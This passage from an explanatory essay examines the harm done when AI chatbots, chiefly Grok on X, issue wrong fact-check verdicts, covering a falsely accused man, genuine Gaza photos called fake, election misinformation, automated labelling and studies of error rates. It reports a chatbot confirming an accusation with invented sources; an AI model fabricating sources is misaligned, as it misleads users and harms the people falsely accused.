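A wrong verdict usually harms someone other than the person who asked for it. Someone who asked Grok about Mallinson came away, at worst, with a false belief about a stranger. Mallinson lost his accounts and part of his social life, although he had asked nothing and could not have known that an answer about him existed until others used it. A company that improves its chatbot by studying user satisfaction would miss this kind of harm, because an asker who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

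Wrong refutations hurt people who are trying to convince others of something true. The photographers and editors in the Gaza cases had to defend accurate work. The stakes were higher for the children in the pictures and others in their situation, since a photograph of hunger works as a warning only if people believe it is recent. Such errors also feed what researchers call the liar's dividend, which lets people dismiss genuine evidence as fake because it is widely known that AI can make convincing fakes. A chatbot that calls a real video fake gives them a source to cite. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated media, examined several videos of the Kirk shooting after people claimed that AI had made them, and found no sign of tampering.

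Readers in an emergency have little time to notice an error. If somebody near Glasgow Central had asked whether the photograph of the fire was real, Grok's answer could have led them to ignore a danger close by. Readers also have little time to catch errors about deadlines. AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) describes an earlier case in which Grok told users that the deadline for changing the presidential ballot had passed in nine states, implying that Kamala Harris could not replace Joe Biden as a candidate. The deadline had not passed in any of them. The senior election officials of five states complained to Musk in a letter that the error had reached millions of people and gone uncorrected for more than a week.

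A verdict also reaches people who never asked for one. Few people see a typical Grok reply, but users copied the answers about the Bondi survivor and the Gaza pictures into their own posts. Pro-Kremlin sources cited a false Google AI summary to claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find him. In such cases people use the verdict as evidence for the next rumour, and correcting the original answer does not correct the copies.

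### When a label triggers action

Readers can ignore a wrong verdict only if the post is still visible. If 5% of claims were false and a platform automatically hid every post that the assumed system refuted, it would hide 950 true posts along with 400 false ones. People whose true posts were hidden would have to notice, complain and prove their case, and readers would not know what they had missed.

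Platforms and governments already attach consequences to fact-checks, but people make the decisions in the best-known schemes. Meta reduces the reach of Facebook and Instagram posts that journalists at its fact-checking partners rate false. One partner, AFP, was working for the programme in 26 languages in December 2025. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets a government minister order a correction or a removal, and those who disobey risk a fine or prison. In 2023, India's government tried to give its own fact-checking unit the power to flag false statements about official business. Platforms that left flagged statements up could have lost their legal protection for users' posts. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024.

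None of these three schemes relies on a language model's verdict. A fact-checker or an official may still consult a chatbot, and the public would probably not find out. X comes closer to automatic consequences. In October 2023, Musk announced that posts corrected by a Community Note would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue. By June 2026, X's own bot was writing about half of the visible notes, so if X still applies the rule, a note drafted by a language model can cost the poster money. The penalty still depends on human raters, who decide whether the note appears.

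Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. The models assess whether a post breaks Meta's rules, not whether a rumour is true, and a second opinion can prevent a wrong removal as well as cause one.

Official bodies can also spread a model's output without any scheme. During the search for Kirk's killer, Grok produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one and later warned that AI had apparently distorted the suspect's face and clothing. The AI Incident Database records a similar incident in January 2026 involving X's image generation, and lists private citizens falsely accused of crimes among those harmed. Although these were invented pictures rather than verdicts, they show how quickly the police and the public can treat a model's guess as information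 about a real person.

Human review would remove most of the wrong refutations before they had any effect. In the assumed example, reviewers would check the 1,350 refuted claims instead of all 10,000, which at four hours each would take 5,400 hours instead of 40,000. Perfect reviewers would clear all 950 true claims, but the 100 false claims that the system had missed would still get through. The platform would also have to decide whether to keep the posts visible during review, since the delay would hurt true posts if they were hidden and help false ones if they were not.

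### The cost of leaving rumours alone

Defenders of automated verdicts can reply that the alternative is often no answer. Before anyone knew who had killed Kirk, people spread rumours without needing a chatbot. Abels and colleagues describe a video that supposedly showed the killer escaping, which gained 9.5 million views but came from a July shooting in Nevada. Other posts accused a comedian whom hoaxers have blamed for mass shootings for almost a decade, and a commentator on live television speculated that a supporter of Kirk might have fired the gun in celebration. A fake picture from the Trump–Xi dinner, different from the one Novak tested, fooled Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who called it "Photo of the year" before deleting his post.

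Human fact-checking can take hours or days, while Grok answers within minutes. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material, but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language site Factnameh. Those answers brought existing fact-checks to people who might never have looked for them. Chatbots also debunked most of the foreign propaganda in NPR's test, and ChatGPT and Gemini both rejected the altered dinner picture before any Community Note appeared.

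In the assumed example with 5% of claims false, the system corrects 400 false claims and discredits 950 true ones. Its verdicts do more good than harm only if the average correction does more than about 2.4 times as much good as the average wrong refutation does harm. If half of the claims are false, the verdicts break even when a correction does only an eighth as much good as a wrong refutation does harm. The same system could therefore be useful to people who ask about doubtful posts but harmful as an automatic label on every post. These calculations leave out the false claims that the system labels "supported", which may do extra harm by reassuring people who had doubts.

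Slow human checking is a good reason to answer quickly, but a weaker reason to give a firm verdict. On the evening of Kirk's death, a chatbot could have immediately and correctly told people that no authority had named a suspect and that it had found no report naming Mallinson. Readers do not always treat such an answer as neutral, but it would have harmed Mallinson less than a confirmation with invented sources.

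Some human checks are also quick. DW traced the Gaza photograph with a reverse image search, which any reader can run in seconds, and the New York Times had interviewed Mallinson by the day after the shooting. A chatbot that pointed people to such tools and reports could save them time without giving its own verdict.

### How often this happens

Reports of individual cases cannot show how often chatbots are wrong, because journalists write about striking mistakes and have little reason to report ordinary correct answers. Researchers who collect incidents depend on what journalists publish. For instance, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents gathers its entries automatically from news sources. Grok probably appears in so many cases because its answers on X are public, while most conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini are private.

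With so many requests, a handful of cases can't show how often the answers are wrong. Renault and colleagues counted roughly 1.56 million requests in 2025. If one answer in a thousand were seriously wrong, there would be about 1,560 wrong answers, more than enough to account for every incident described here. If one in ten were, there would be about 156,000. News reports would look much the same in either case, because newspapers print only a few examples.

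Tests with a fixed list of questions give better estimates, although their questions are usually hard. In *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén put 766 queries to Grok about 46 viral items from the 2026 World Cup, and about four in ten answers were wrong. The study averaged more than 16 queries per item, so the result depends heavily on which items the researchers chose. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in three languages whether internationally famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Fake videos of two rock singers doing so had spread in March, and fact-checkers had exposed them. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. The question is so broad that a "yes" may not always have come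 from the fake videos, but one answer named the musician Serj Tankian, and the reporters could find no such criticism by him.

DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran and found inaccurate and contradictory answers from Grok. This is better evidence than a few screenshots, but estimating an error rate would require fact-checking a random sample of the posts.

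Case reports can also miss harm. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of murder finds out and may speak to a newspaper. Someone who ignored a true warning because a chatbot called it fake may never connect the resulting harm to the chatbot, and a photographer cannot count the people who dismissed a genuine picture for the same reason. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often chatbots fail and understate how much of the damage comes from wrong refutations.
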